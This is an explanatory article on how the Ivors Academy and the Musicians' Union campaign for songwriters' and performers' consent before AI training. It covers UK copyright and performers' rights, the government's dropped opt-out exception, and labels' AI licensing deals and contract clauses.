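# The Ivors Academy and the Musicians' Union on AI training and consent

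## The two organisations and the rights their members hold

The Ivors Academy is the professional body for songwriters and composers in the UK, and in 2026 it also launched in Ireland. The Musicians' Union (MU) is the UK's trade union for working musicians. Both campaign over generative AI, software that produces new music, text or images after training on large amounts of existing work. They argue that AI companies should get permission before training on music, and that this permission should come from the people who wrote and played it as well as from the publishers and record labels that control the rights. The two bodies mostly agree with the labels and publishers on the first demand but often disagree with them on the second. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who owns what in a piece of recorded music.

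### Whom each body represents

The Academy dates from 1944 and is a not-for-profit, according to Hot Press' *The Ivors Academy welcome Sinn Féin motion* (2026). The public knows it mainly for the Ivor Novello Awards. The Ivors Academy's *Response to WIPO's call for comments on the draft issues paper*, a submission to the United Nations agency for intellectual property, put the Academy's membership in the thousands and described members as writing everything "from song to symphony". The Academy has since added a free "Discovery" tier, which Record of the Day's *The Ivors Academy unveils free membership, new brand and website* describes as a way to follow and support its campaigns, so total membership is now a poor guide to how many professional writers belong.

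Members elect a Senate of 40 songwriters and composers, which picks up to 11 of its own members for the board of directors, according to Music Week's *Ivors Academy elects 40 songwriters and composers to Senate*. The board chooses the chair, currently Tom Gray of the band Gomez. Roberto Neri is chief executive and became a Labour life peer in July 2026. UK Music (2026), the umbrella body for the British music industry, welcomed the appointment. Neri is a director of UK Music, and its chief executive, Tom Kiehl, called him "a tireless campaigner for songwriters and composers".

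The MU is the larger organisation, and the law requires it to publish its figures. Its *Annual Return for a Trade Union* lists 36,901 members at the end of 2025 and names Naomi Pohl as general secretary. Subscriptions provided about £7.9 million of that year's £12.2 million income. The union pays an affiliation fee to the Trades Union Congress and gave £36,000 to the Labour Party from a separate political fund, to which 15,005 members contribute. Its *Rule Book 2025* (2025) opens membership to people "following the profession of music", including orchestral players, teachers, session musicians and bands. Members can send a recording contract to the union's advisers before signing it. The union also bargains collectively and has negotiated a standard agreement for session musicians, which is discussed below.

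The Featured Artists Coalition (FAC) represents a narrower group, featured artists, who are the acts whose names are on a release. Session musicians are hired to play on the same release, usually without billing, and look to the MU for representation. Many people do both kinds of work. The MU and the FAC worked with the singer Kelli-Leigh to issue joint guidance on studio collaborations, and Fiddy's *MU X FAC X Kelli-Leigh* introduced her as both an FAC ambassador and an MU member. The Academy's Senate shows a similar overlap, since Paloma Faith and Tinie Tempah, both famous as performers, won seats there as songwriters.

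All three bodies belong to the Council of Music Makers (CMM), along with the Music Managers Forum and the Music Producers Guild. Hits Daily Double, a music trade publication, reported the CMM's launch with the same five members, including the Academy under its older name, BASCA. Labels and publishers are not members. The CMM uses "music-makers" for songwriters, artists, musicians and studio producers, and "rights-holders" for whoever controls the legal rights in what they make. This distinction is important to its campaigning. The CMM's *UK music-makers call for consent, respect and remuneration* lists five "fundamentals" for music AI, the first of which is that rights-holders cannot infer a music-maker's consent.

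### One track and its owners

Suppose one person writes the words of a song and another writes the tune. A singer records it for release under her own name. A guitarist comes in for an afternoon to play a part the writers have given him. A studio producer runs the session and shapes the sound, and a record label organises and pays for the recording.

Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the main UK copyright statute, the author of a work is the person who creates it and is normally the first owner of its copyright. A song's lyricist therefore owns the words, and its composer owns the tune. The Act calls the combination a "work of co-authorship" but still treats it as two works. If the two write everything together and their contributions are not distinct, the result is a work of joint authorship and both are first owners. If a composer is an employee, for example at a games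 studio, the employer is the first owner of what the composer writes in the course of the job, unless they have agreed otherwise.

**The recording** has a separate copyright from the song, with a separate owner. A song must be original to qualify, whereas a recording qualifies unless it is a copy of an earlier recording. CopyrightUser's *The Musician and the Machine* gives the example of a band that records several nearly identical takes, each of which gets its own copyright. Part I of the Act makes the "producer" the author of a recording and defines the producer as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making it. *Recapturing Master Recordings* explains that this is typically the record company, a production company or even the studio, since one of these made the session financially possible. It is usually neither the band nor the person at the mixing desk.

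In this example, the label owns the recording without anyone having to sign it over. The studio producer may have done as much as anybody to shape how the track sounds, but that doesn't give them any copyright in the recording. Ownership is less clear when there is no label. Complete Music Update, a trade news service, noted that artists, session players and producers now often collaborate without one. The statutory producer could then be the singer, the studio producer or both, depending on who made the arrangements for the recording. This is one reason the MU and the FAC urge people to write the terms down.

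The singer and the guitarist each have rights in their own performance. Under the 1988 Act, these rights are separate from any copyright in the song or the recording. Anyone who copies a recording of a substantial part of the performance needs the performer's consent, even for a transient copy, which exists only briefly while a machine does something else. Performers don't have to be famous to have these rights, and the government's guidance, *Performers' rights* (2019), gives backing vocalists as an example of people who qualify. It states that the rights in a released sound recording last for 70 years from release.

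Before anyone signs a contract, the lyricist, the composer, the label, the singer and the guitarist each hold a right in the finished track.

Contracts usually reduce that number to two. The writers give a publisher the copyright in the song, or an exclusive licence of it, in return for a share of the income. The singer assigns (transfers) her performers' rights to the label in return for royalties, and the label can then use those rights, license them or refuse to license them. The guitarist typically assigns his too, but for a single fee. According to the official guidance, session musicians often transfer their rights to the producer of the recording for a one-off payment. The Songwriting Academy's *Session Musician Agreement* (2024), a sample contract for small productions, has the musician assign his rights to the owner of the recording in its opening clauses. Labels have traditionally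 used the template that the MU negotiated with the BPI, the record labels' trade association.

| Right | First owner | Who usually controls it after contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Lyricist | Publisher |
| Tune | Composer | Publisher |
| Recording | Label, as statutory "producer" | Label |
| Singer's performance | Singer | Label, in return for royalties |
| Guitarist's performance | Guitarist | Label, in return for a one-off fee |

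When a radio station broadcasts the track or a shop plays it, the Act still gives both performers a right to "equitable remuneration", a fair payment from the owner of the recording. They can assign this right only to a collecting society, a body that gathers such payments for many musicians, and a contract term excluding it has no effect. In the UK the society is PPL. According to *Musicians Rights In Practice* (Kear, 2019), PPL pays half to the rightsholder and half to the performers, with 65% of the performers' half going to featured artists and 35% to everyone else. Out of £100, the label would get £50, the singer £32.50 and the guitarist, as the only hired player, £17.50.

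Performers also have moral rights to be credited and to object to distortions that harm their reputation. The British Copyright Council advises performers that they can waive these rights but cannot assign them. Once a recording has been out for 50 years, session players share a fund worth 20% of the previous year's sales revenue, and a performer can reclaim assigned rights if the label has stopped selling the recording or making it available.

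For AI training, though, the important right is control over copying, which the guitarist has sold. Equitable remuneration applies when someone plays or broadcasts the recording, but not when a company copies the file to train a model. Moral rights might matter if a model's output mangled or misattributed his playing, but they give him no general veto over copying. He could regain control over copying only through the right to reclaim, which covers recordings more than 50 years old that the label has neglected.

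### What training copies, and when the law allows it

To train a music model, a developer first collects and stores a very large number of audio files. Software converts each file into numbers, often a compressed code for every fraction of a second of sound. The model then receives part of a track and predicts a missing part or what comes next. The software measures the error in the prediction and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce it. After enough repetitions across enough tracks, the model can generate new music. Training on lyrics works in much the same way, using words instead of sound. The developer copies each file when downloading it, often again when converting it, and temporarily whenever the data passes through a computer's memory.

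Copying the finished track copies the words, the tune, the recording and both performances, while copying a lyric sheet copies only the words. Developers may also want material that the public never hears. The law firm Venable (2026) includes stems and session files among the things a training permission can cover. A stem is a single element of a recording, such as the guitar, so a company could in principle license the guitarist's recorded part without the rest of the song.

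A text and data mining exception allows people to copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without the rightsholder's permission. The UK already has a narrow one in section 29A of the 1988 Act, which lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis solely for non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable and may not pass the copy on without the copyright owner's permission. A parallel provision covers recordings of performances. Rightsholders cannot use a contract to forbid copying that meets these conditions. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for researchers, warns that the exception does not permit mining for any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. A company training a music model for sale therefore cannot rely on it, which is why the Academy and the MU so strongly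 opposed the government's 2024 proposal for a wider exception.

Much of that argument is about what a developer may do when a rights holder has said nothing. An opt-out lets the developer use a work unless someone has refused in an approved way, while opt-in consent requires specific agreement first. The difference is large for a songwriter who has kept her own rights, but may be smaller for the guitarist. If he has assigned his rights, the label formally decides whether to agree under an opt-in or refuse under an opt-out, and neither system requires anyone to ask him.

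The Academy, the MU and the FAC reject that view of who holds authority. In June 2026 they signed an open letter, the European Music Managers Alliance's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026), which describes artists and songwriters as "the primary holders of many of the rights at stake". The letter lists moral, neighbouring, image and personality rights, "neighbouring" being the usual international term for a group of rights that includes those of performers. UK law only partly supports this claim. Moral rights stay with the individual unless waived. Performers' rights start with the performer, but the most valuable of them commonly pass to the label. The CMM itself has asked the government to clarify and strengthen personality rights, which suggests that they are not yet well established.

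Some music-makers also have less leverage than others. Wolters Kluwer's *Report on a roundtable on music, generative AI, and copyright* summarises a meeting of lawyers and industry figures at University College London. Participants observed that successful efforts to secure payment and credit for AI use have focused almost exclusively on major labels and featured artists, and that session musicians are often left out of the discussion. An AI company that wants to train on the example track could get licences from the publisher and the label, and would then have permission from every party that controls a right in it. The two writers, the singer and the guitarist might learn of the deal from the news.

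## Consent from AI companies: the dispute over a copyright exception

A company that copies a commercial recording in the UK to train a music model for sale currently needs a licence from whoever controls the rights. The UK government proposed to change that in a consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The Musicians' Union and the Ivors Academy both opposed the government's preferred option.

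### The four options

The consultation offered four options, numbered from 0 to 3, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | Change to the law | Training on a song whose owner has said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Needs a licence, apart from narrow exceptions |
| 1 | Stronger copyright, with licensing in all cases | Needs a licence |
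| 2 | A broad data mining exception | Allowed |
| 3 | A data mining exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | Allowed until the owner reserves the rights |

The government preferred option 3, which would have let a developer copy any work to which it had lawful access, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder had reserved the rights. For works online, the reservation would have had to be machine-readable, so that software could detect it. The exception would have covered only the copying involved in analysis, so a service that reproduced a song in its output would still have needed permission.

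Ministers had three objectives, which they called control, access and transparency. They wanted rightsholders to be able to license their work and charge for it, developers to have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone to know more about the material used to train models. Option 3 addressed each objective to some extent, and it resembled an existing exception in EU law. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* also records complaints from AI developers that they struggled to get enough data to train large models in the UK. Option 3 would have weakened rightsholders' position compared with existing law, but its opt-out could be seen as a concession because, as Complete Music Update (2024) pointed out, the previous government's 2022 plan for an exception had not included one.

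### What the union and the Academy asked for

The MU published its objections in late January 2025. Law360's *Music Union Warns Gov't Over AI Copyright Exception* (2025) reported that the union thought it unclear who could reserve rights and how creators could make sure their works were flagged. The union also questioned why an exception should cover music at all. It could see a case for using private medical data to find cures, but saw no comparable benefit to society from AI-generated songs.

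The Academy and the MU also spoke jointly through the CMM. In a statement published in Music Week's *Music industry voices concerns as UK government launches consultation on copyright*, the CMM called the consultation a chance to "protect individual creators' rights" and to help a licensing market develop. The Academy's chief executive, Roberto Neri, has since described transparency, fair pay and control as "non-negotiable" in a statement published in Record of the Day's *Impact of Gen AI on the music industry*.

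The fullest list of the union's demands is in the Musicians' Union's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a sample motion that members can put to their local Labour parties. It has five principles:

- AI firms should have a legal duty to get "explicit consent from human creators" before training on their work.
- They should label AI-generated works.
- Composers and performers should get a fair share of the revenue from AI-generated music.
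- AI firms should publish a record of the works they have used for training and keep it up to date.
- Individuals should have stronger publicity, personality and personal data rights, which neither AI companies nor record labels could exploit without the person's explicit consent.

According to Complete Music Update (2024), the union had named only three objectives in September 2024: consent, labelling and pay. The two it added later would help musicians find out when their work is used and stop it. The phrase "human creators" also goes beyond current copyright law, under which a licence from a label or publisher can be enough.

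### The case against an opt-out

Some of the opposition was a matter of principle. UK Music, to which both organisations belong, told the consultation that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". For anyone who accepts this, even a perfectly designed opt-out is wrong. The best reply is that copyright protects how a work expresses something, not the facts or patterns in it. On this view, a data mining exception lets a machine extract unprotected information that a person could have extracted by hand. Google's response similarly described generative models as networks of "learned relationships" rather than databases. But a person who studies a thousand songs doesn't then produce songs on an industrial scale, and the government accepted that a model's outputs may compete with the creators whose work it was trained on. The consultation didn't settle this disagreement, and much of the argument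 was about whether an opt-out could work in practice.

The union's first practical objection was that developers had already taken the music. It compared the proposal to "negotiating with a burglar about the contents of your house" when the van is already loaded. It wanted payment for works already scraped (collected automatically from websites) and the ability to stop their continued use, and it predicted that AI firms would call removal too difficult and expensive. OpenAI made a version of this argument, telling the consultation that if rightsholders could opt out at any time, each training run would bring "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Many developers wanted an opt-out to count only if it was in place when they acquired the data.

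The developers' position has a technical basis, because a trained model normally holds no stored file of a song that a developer could delete. But this also confirms the union's premise, since an opt-out that applies only when data is acquired comes too late for everything already collected. The premise does little to favour opt-in over opt-out, because a strict opt-in law passed tomorrow wouldn't remove a song from an existing model either. The objection works better as an argument for paying people for past use.

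A second difficulty is that songs appear in many places their writers don't control, such as streaming services, lyric sites and other people's videos. Google said rightsholders should have "choice and control" and pointed to existing tools such as robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. This may work well for a newspaper that publishes on its own site, but it helps songwriters much less because they can't edit the file on somebody else's site.

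A central register of reserved works would deal with most of this problem, and rightsholders wanted a single opt-out to bind every developer and cover every copy. AI developers generally opposed opt-outs that broad and preferred signals attached to a particular location. The requirement for lawful access would have helped a little, since rightsholders read it as excluding pirated copies, but it wouldn't have helped with lyrics that a licensed website displays to any visitor.

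A register of opt-outs would still need a rule about who can make an entry. Respondents asked what would happen if one collaborator on a work opted out and the others did not. Alina Trapova of University College London listed other open questions from the EU debate, including whether a collecting society could opt out on behalf of all its members. The government had promised more certainty than EU law provides, but there was little agreement among respondents on how to achieve it.

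The union's third objection was that tagging works takes time and expertise. Large companies can pay for both, whereas a self-employed composer may not know the system exists. Many individuals submitted a template response making the same point, and the Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out large numbers of works would be "impossible" for individual creators. *Copyright and AI* (2025), a submission from the academic copyright research centre CREATe, also concluded that an opt-out would be technically difficult and would increase costs.

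Several developers of large models thought opting out could be made easy, but they still opposed option 3 because they expected so many people to opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. According to the government's own analysis, developers would need licences much as they do now if most rightsholders opted out, and the result would look like option 2 if few did because the process was too hard. An easy process might still leave some work available, since many people who post things online may not mind AI companies using them, but this seems unlikely for professional music. Option 3 would therefore give developers much of what they wanted only if the opt-out worked badly, which was probably the most damaging criticism of it.

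The burden on small AI companies is a better argument for an exception. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said that its smaller members found it hard to get large amounts of data under current law. A start-up may lack the money and legal advice to train in another country, as a large developer can. Requiring consent for everything could therefore favour the biggest companies. Collective licensing, in which one body licenses many creators' works on common terms, might ease the problem, but that market is still new.

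### Why both bodies want training records

A songwriter usually can't tell from a model's output whether her song was in the training data. If a developer ignores her refusal, she may never find out, and if she suspects it, she will have little evidence to take to court. This is true under both an opt-in and an opt-out. The MU therefore wants published records that would let musicians discover and challenge uses of their music, and a duty on AI firms to respond quickly. In July 2026 the Academy also asked the Irish government to make AI services disclose the music they train on. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* argued that detailed, enforceable transparency rules would also encourage licensing, presumably because a developer is more likely to pay for a work if it can't hide having used it.

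Many of the respondents who chose option 1 were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it. A House of Lords committee took a similar view in March 2026. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee blamed the threat to creators on widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency, and did not think the law was outdated.

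Technology companies also supported transparency, but they wanted commitments to be high-level and led by industry. A developer could truthfully state that it trained on "publicly available audio" without telling a songwriter whether her songs were used. A list of individual works would be far more useful to her but more expensive to produce, especially if the scraped files don't include reliable information about who wrote them.

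When the duty begins also matters. *C10 AI and the creative industries*, a motion at the TUC's congress, calls in its passage on journalists for developers to reveal their training sources where breaches have occurred. The MU wants records kept in every case. This is more demanding but makes more sense, because people often need the records to discover a breach.

### Suno, Ireland and models trained abroad

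While ministers still favoured the opt-out, the Academy demanded that Suno, whose software generates songs from text prompts, withdraw its lyrics generator, ReMi. Simpson, in *Stealing the work, art and livelihoods of lyricists, songwriters and composers*, described a test in which Complete Music Update asked ReMi for a 1980s Australian pop song about paying dues to native people, with male vocals and in the style of the band Midnight Oil. ReMi returned the entire lyrics of the band's hit "Beds Are Burning", even though Suno had said that guardrails would keep the output original. Neri said that AI firms must get permission and pay before using members' lyrics, compositions or melodies.

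This is strong as a complaint about copying. Under existing UK law, a service that generates a substantial part of a song without a licence may infringe copyright, and option 3 wouldn't have changed that. When the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in Germany, the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics a model produced were evidence that it had memorised them.

This result is less useful as a test of the Academy's position on training. The prompts came close to describing one particular song, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get somebody else's lyrics. More importantly, Suno could in principle filter copied lyrics from the output, but the lyricist would still not have consented to the training. The Academy objects to that training even if the model never repeats a line. Without copied lyrics as evidence, the songwriter would have to rely on the developer's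 records.

The Academy's campaign in Ireland may be inconsistent with its campaign in the UK, where it had spent more than a year fighting an opt-out. Neri wrote to the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, as Ireland took over the EU presidency in July 2026. According to Hot Press' *The Ivors Academy urges Irish government to use EU presidency to lead* (2026), he asked for a framework for musicians who opt in to AI licensing and protection for those who refuse. Later that month the Academy backed a motion in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, from Aengus Ó Snodaigh of Sinn Féin. Hot Press quoted the motion as seeking laws on "fair remuneration, licensing, opt-outs and legal protections for creators".

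The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because EU law already allows commercial data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, and Ireland can't repeal that by itself. A better opt-out would help an Irish songwriter, whereas in the UK it would have come with a new exception and left songwriters worse off. Still, "opt-outs" is a weaker word than the Academy normally uses. In a joint welcome (Byrne, *Music Creator Organisations Welcome Dáil Support for Stronger AI Copyright Protections*), the Academy and two other Irish music organisations called the motion a step towards ensuring that AI systems cannot use music without consent. The three organisations may hope for that, but an opt-out doesn't guarantee it.

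The Dáil adopted the motion unanimously (Glynn, 2026, *Motion to protect copyright of Irish artists*). The motion puts political pressure on the government but doesn't change the law. Its other requests included reserving state arts funding for human creators and giving the creative industries a place on Ireland's AI Advisory Council (Complete Music Update, 2026). The junior minister Niamh Smyth accepted artists' concerns about AI but also spoke of embracing its opportunities (The Anglo-Celt, *Minister admits artists' AI concerns are 'legitimate'*).

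Training abroad is the hardest case for both bodies. Copyright is territorial, so copying generally falls under the law of the country where it happens. Large AI firms told the consultation that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. There, they argue, training is covered by "fair use", a flexible defence to infringement. A British songwriter could therefore have a full right to refuse under UK law that doesn't apply to the copying she objects to.

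In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture library Getty argued that Stability AI was liable under UK rules on importing and dealing in infringing copies, even though the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, abroad. In 2025 the High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced a copy of a protected work. The court found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Under this ruling, a model trained on lyrics might be an infringing copy only if it had memorised them.

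Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, asking the judges to hold Stability AI liable in the UK. A ruling would leave other issues open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. If the judges decide that a model could be an infringing copy merely because its developer made it by unlicensed copying, the demand for consent would reach many models trained abroad. If they uphold the High Court's reading, UK consent rules would mostly affect training in the UK. That includes some fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection such as one composer's catalogue. The government thought UK firms would find fine-tuning harder to move overseas.

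Supporters of an exception also argue that AI companies can train their models abroad. The Startup Coalition told the consultation that companies would train on UK data whether or not rightsholders opted out, and that the UK would only miss "the economic upside". This is a serious point, but it depends on whether an exception would bring training to the UK. The government concluded that an opt-out exception might not be decisive for many firms, because energy costs, computing facilities and other countries' laws also affect where they train.

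### After the consultation

The government received 11,520 responses. In December 2025 it reported that 88% of those who used the online form wanted licensing in all cases and 3% wanted the opt-out (IPWatchdog, *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted*, 2025). When the government added the preferences of people who had replied by email, support for licensing in all cases fell to 81%, support for no change was 10%, and support for the opt-out stayed at 3%.

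Many responses repeated or built on templates from campaigners, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Complete Music Update (2025) noted that the government insisted the large response from creators partly explained the result. The 3% is still revealing, because technology companies were among the intended beneficiaries of option 3, yet some of the largest preferred a broader exception or wanted changes.

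On 18 March 2026 the UK Government announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strength of the opposition, gaps in the evidence and unsettled law in other countries. It left copyright law as it was and said it would consider other approaches. It proposed to work with industry to develop best practice on training records, which might inform legislation later. It also declined to intervene in the licensing market or to extend UK copyright to models trained abroad, partly because developers might respond by withdrawing their products from the UK.

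The MU and the Academy had defeated the proposal they most disliked, but had not won a duty to publish training records or a right for individual creators to be asked for consent. UK Music's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* welcomed the reversal but added that rejecting a bad policy did not establish a good one.

By the autumn it was unclear who was in charge of the policy. The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026) is a letter of 13 October from the committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray. She asked him which minister and department were now responsible. She put six questions to him and requested answers by 30 October. She asked what the government was doing to help smaller creators with collective licensing, and when it would launch a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a real person's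 voice or appearance) that it had planned for the summer. Finally, she asked when it would publish its review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data.

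## Consent inside licensing deals: labels, publishers and music-makers

The Musicians' Union and the Ivors Academy want AI companies to get consent from individual songwriters and performers, even when the companies have a licence from a label or publisher. This demand became urgent in late 2025, when major record companies that had been suing AI music companies began to license music to them.

### From the 2023 motion to the 2025 statement

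The union took the demand to the Trades Union Congress (TUC) in *Motion 43 AI* (2023), which the TUC merged with other motions. The union wanted any licensing scheme for AI training to let "the original human creators, not just the current rights holders" decide whether a company could use their work. It also wanted this right to be "unwaivable", so that creators could not give it up in a contract.

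Performers already have one right that a contract can't remove, equitable remuneration for broadcasts, but it only entitles them to money. An unwaivable right to decide would be much stronger, because a label couldn't promise a recording to an AI company without the consent of everyone who played on it. It would protect a session guitarist who would otherwise sign the right away for an afternoon's fee, but it would also prevent a songwriter from selling the decision to her publisher, even at a price she liked.

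The Council Of Music Makers (CMM), through which the union and the Academy campaign with the FAC, took a slightly softer line in September 2023. Its *Five fundamentals for music and AI* asked for the explicit consent of individual music-makers before training, but not for a right that nobody could waive, so a clearly worded contract clause might have been enough.

In late October 2025 Universal Music settled its copyright claim against Udio, a company whose software generates songs, and licensed the company for a new AI music platform, according to Music Business Worldwide. Universal said the deal showed its commitment to "do what's right by our artists and songwriters". In November the Council of Music Makers (CMM) replied with a sharper statement, *Action Required*, which lists three "non-negotiables": consent, control and compensation.

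| | September 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | Before training on the music | Before including the music in any AI licensing deal |
| Form of consent | Explicit, never inferred | Explicit, and opt-in instead of opt-out |
| AI outputs | Covered mainly through personality rights and pay | Music-makers have "full control" |
| Income to share | Financial rewards of music AI | All AI income, including equity and legal settlements |
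| Training data | AI companies keep and publish complete records | Not among the three demands |

The most important change is in timing. The 2023 wording would have let a label license its whole catalogue and then collect the individual permissions before training began. Under the 2025 wording, the label would have to leave out any song whose makers hadn't yet agreed.

The demand for control over outputs is harder to meet. An AI company can block prompts that name a songwriter, or stop users from uploading her song to make a remix. But tracing an ordinary output to one song among millions is much harder, so developers may not currently be able to offer "full control" to anyone whose music stays in the training data.

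The CMM published a longer white paper with the statement. In the passage that Complete Music Update quoted, the CMM attacked technology companies for trying to "plunder a century's worth of human creativity", whereas in the statement it mainly criticised labels and streaming platforms. The CMM also complained that the major record companies had not answered questions it sent them in July 2023 about how they would license AI.

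### Default opt-ins and AI clauses

By June 2026, creators' organisations were objecting to specific letters and contracts. In an open letter coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance, they said that major labels and publishers were telling artists and songwriters they would be opted in to AI uses by default. People signing new deals were finding AI clauses among the standard terms. The organisations wanted consent to be limited to a specific purpose and period, and artists to be able to refuse without losing the deal.

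Reports differ on how many organisations signed because the list grew. The version dated 22 June has 29 names. Music Week (2026) gave the total as 29 but listed 31 names, including two American groups missing from that version. Both lists include the Academy and the FAC but not the MU. The MU is among the 37 names on the version that the European Music Managers Alliance later put on its website, so it seems to have signed after publication.

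The labels' public promises mostly don't cover what the letter asks for, though they sound similar. The major companies have said they will ask artists before allowing AI clones of their voices, and songwriters before allowing AI remixes. But they are not seeking general consent before licensing music for training, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). Trade writers also use "opt-in" for deals in which a catalogue stays out until its rightsholder agrees, and Interspace Music's *Every AI Music Licensing Deal in 2026 Is Opt-In* (2026) points out that this leaves the choice with the rightsholder. A deal could therefore be accurately described as opt-in even if no one had asked the singer about training.

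*Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* (Wieduwilt, 2026) summarised a Billboard investigation that found AI terms in contracts from three companies. B1 Recordings, which Sony owns, gave itself "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use recordings in generative AI systems. The other two companies were the French distributor Believe and the music company BMG. One manager negotiated a right of approval for his client, Paul Harris, but it didn't extend to any blanket licence covering all or much of Sony's catalogue. This exception is large because a company training a general music model is likely to want a blanket licence.

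Someone who signs a clause like B1's has arguably given explicit consent, because the contract states it. The letter's signatories reject this if the label made the clause a condition of the contract. Campos Valverde and Kaye (2026) support that objection in *A safe, responsible, and profitable ecosystem of music*, a study of trade conferences and industry statements. They argue that consent in the music business can "often border on coercion" because rightsholders have so much more power than artists. This won't be true of every artist, since one with several competing offers can bargain. A reasonable test is whether the artist could remove the AI clause and still get the deal.

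### Why labels resist asking everyone

The BPI replied for the labels the day after the CMM published the five fundamentals. Its chief executive, Jo Twist, said that "safeguarding human artistry and the interests of creators" was central to labels' work on AI, but she made no commitment to ask individuals. Complete Music Update's *BPI boss responds to the five AI fundamentals* (2023) added that many labels thought it too early to know where the commercial opportunities were. That was a fair point in 2023, but it is much weaker now that AI developers have signed 274 commercial deals across the creative industries, by WPI Economics' count.

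The BPI still tends to treat the artist and the label as one party. In BPI's *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music* (2025), 78.5% of respondents agreed that AI shouldn't use an artist's music or vocals without permission "from the artist or their record label". The result is evidence that the public supports requiring permission, but it can't show whose permission people had in mind. Complete Music Update's *BPI sets out transparency and sovereignty demands to secure “AI licensing boom”* (2026) noted that when the BPI called for the boom in May 2026, it asked the government for more transparency from AI companies but didn't mention artists' worries about the labels' own deals.

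The labels' best argument is that musicians have already consented, by contract. A singer who assigns her rights in return for an advance and royalties has agreed to let the label decide how to exploit the recording, including in ways neither can foresee. Labels invest partly because they get that freedom. If the singer could veto each new technology, the rights would be worth less to a label, and it might offer new artists less for them. Jason Boyarski, a lawyer quoted by Wieduwilt, says some labels hold that they "technically don't need special approvals to train".

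This argument is probably right about many contracts under current law, which is why the two bodies want the law to change, but it is less convincing on fairness. A singer who signed in 1995 could expect her label to sell her records in new formats, but she could hardly have expected it to license those records to a company whose product might compete with her. The managers' representative Annabella Coldrick has also accused the labels of inconsistency because they demand permission from AI companies but don't extend "the same courtesy" to artists.

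Labels can also object to the cost of asking for consent. A label with 100,000 recordings and five contributors on each might need up to 500,000 permissions, though fewer in practice because the same people play on many records. Some contributors won't answer, and an AI company may lose interest in a catalogue full of gaps or decide to train without a licence. But labels can evidently write to at least some of their artists, because they have been sending them letters about default opt-ins. Asking for consent in the same letter would add little cost. The main costs would come from chasing people who don't reply and leaving out the music of those who refuse.

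### Disagreements, missing players and old contracts

The CMM's two statements have no rule for a song whose co-writers disagree about licensing it for training. If each music-maker must agree, any one of them can block the deal. Existing copyright law requires all joint owners of a work to agree to license it, so the CMM's approach would restore a veto that each writer had before signing with a publisher. On a song with eight writers, however, seven may lose income because one refuses. A majority vote would solve that problem, but an outvoted writer would have no real right to refuse.

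Sometimes a developer could train on less than the whole track. If the lyricist refuses but the composer agrees, an instrumental version might be available. If the guitarist refuses, the label could license the other stems. Neither option helps much if the developer wants the finished recording or nobody kept the separate parts.

A missing session player is a harder problem because he hasn't refused. Suppose he played on a single in 1974, the label has lost the paperwork, and nobody knows whether he is alive. The CMM doesn't allow anyone to infer consent, so the recording stays out of the deal even if the singer and both writers want it in. PPL, which already pays performers for broadcasts, may be able to find some of these players. For the rest, the label must either leave the track out or act without one person's permission. Leaving it out seems tolerable, since training on a very large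 catalogue is unlikely to depend on any particular single, although the singer would bear most of the loss.

Music contracts often don't mention AI. Naomi Pohl, the union's general secretary, told Jarvis (2026), in *Andy Burnham ‘gets it’ on challenges facing musicians*, that most artists' contracts predate generative AI. Such a contract can favour either side. If a singer assigned all her rights, the label owns them and doesn't need a clause about AI. If she only licensed certain uses, such as selling and streaming the recording, she can argue that she never licensed AI training. Participants in the University College London roundtable summarised by Wolters Kluwer disagreed about whether older contracts would require labels to share licensing money.

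Pohl proposes a new right for musicians that would require a label or AI developer to "seek permission from the musician" and pay. To help musicians with old contracts, Parliament would have to apply the right to existing recordings and stop labels from claiming it under clauses that transfer any rights the law may create in future. The union's 2023 call for an unwaivable right makes most sense as a response to such clauses.

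### Collective agreements and collective licences

Unions can deal with the imbalance of power by bargaining for many musicians at once. Two Danish musicians' unions are demanding collective AI agreements with record companies because an individual can't frighten a multinational label, according to the headline of Sanganee (2026), in *Musikerforbund mod Al-udbytning*. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents musicians in the United States and Canada, wants its members to be able to approve or reject AI uses of their performances. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reported that the AFM was due to resume talks with the three major labels and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November.

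The American Federation of Musicians is also suing. On its campaign site, *Human Made Human Paid*, it accuses Universal and two Warner labels of breaching their contract with the union by licensing recordings to Udio and its rival Suno without compensating the musicians. Universal says it will keep trying to resolve the issues through bargaining. In the UK, the MU could seek an AI term in its session agreement with the BPI. This term could require the label to ask each player separately, so collective bargaining need not replace individual consent. It would probably help more with future sessions than with old recordings.

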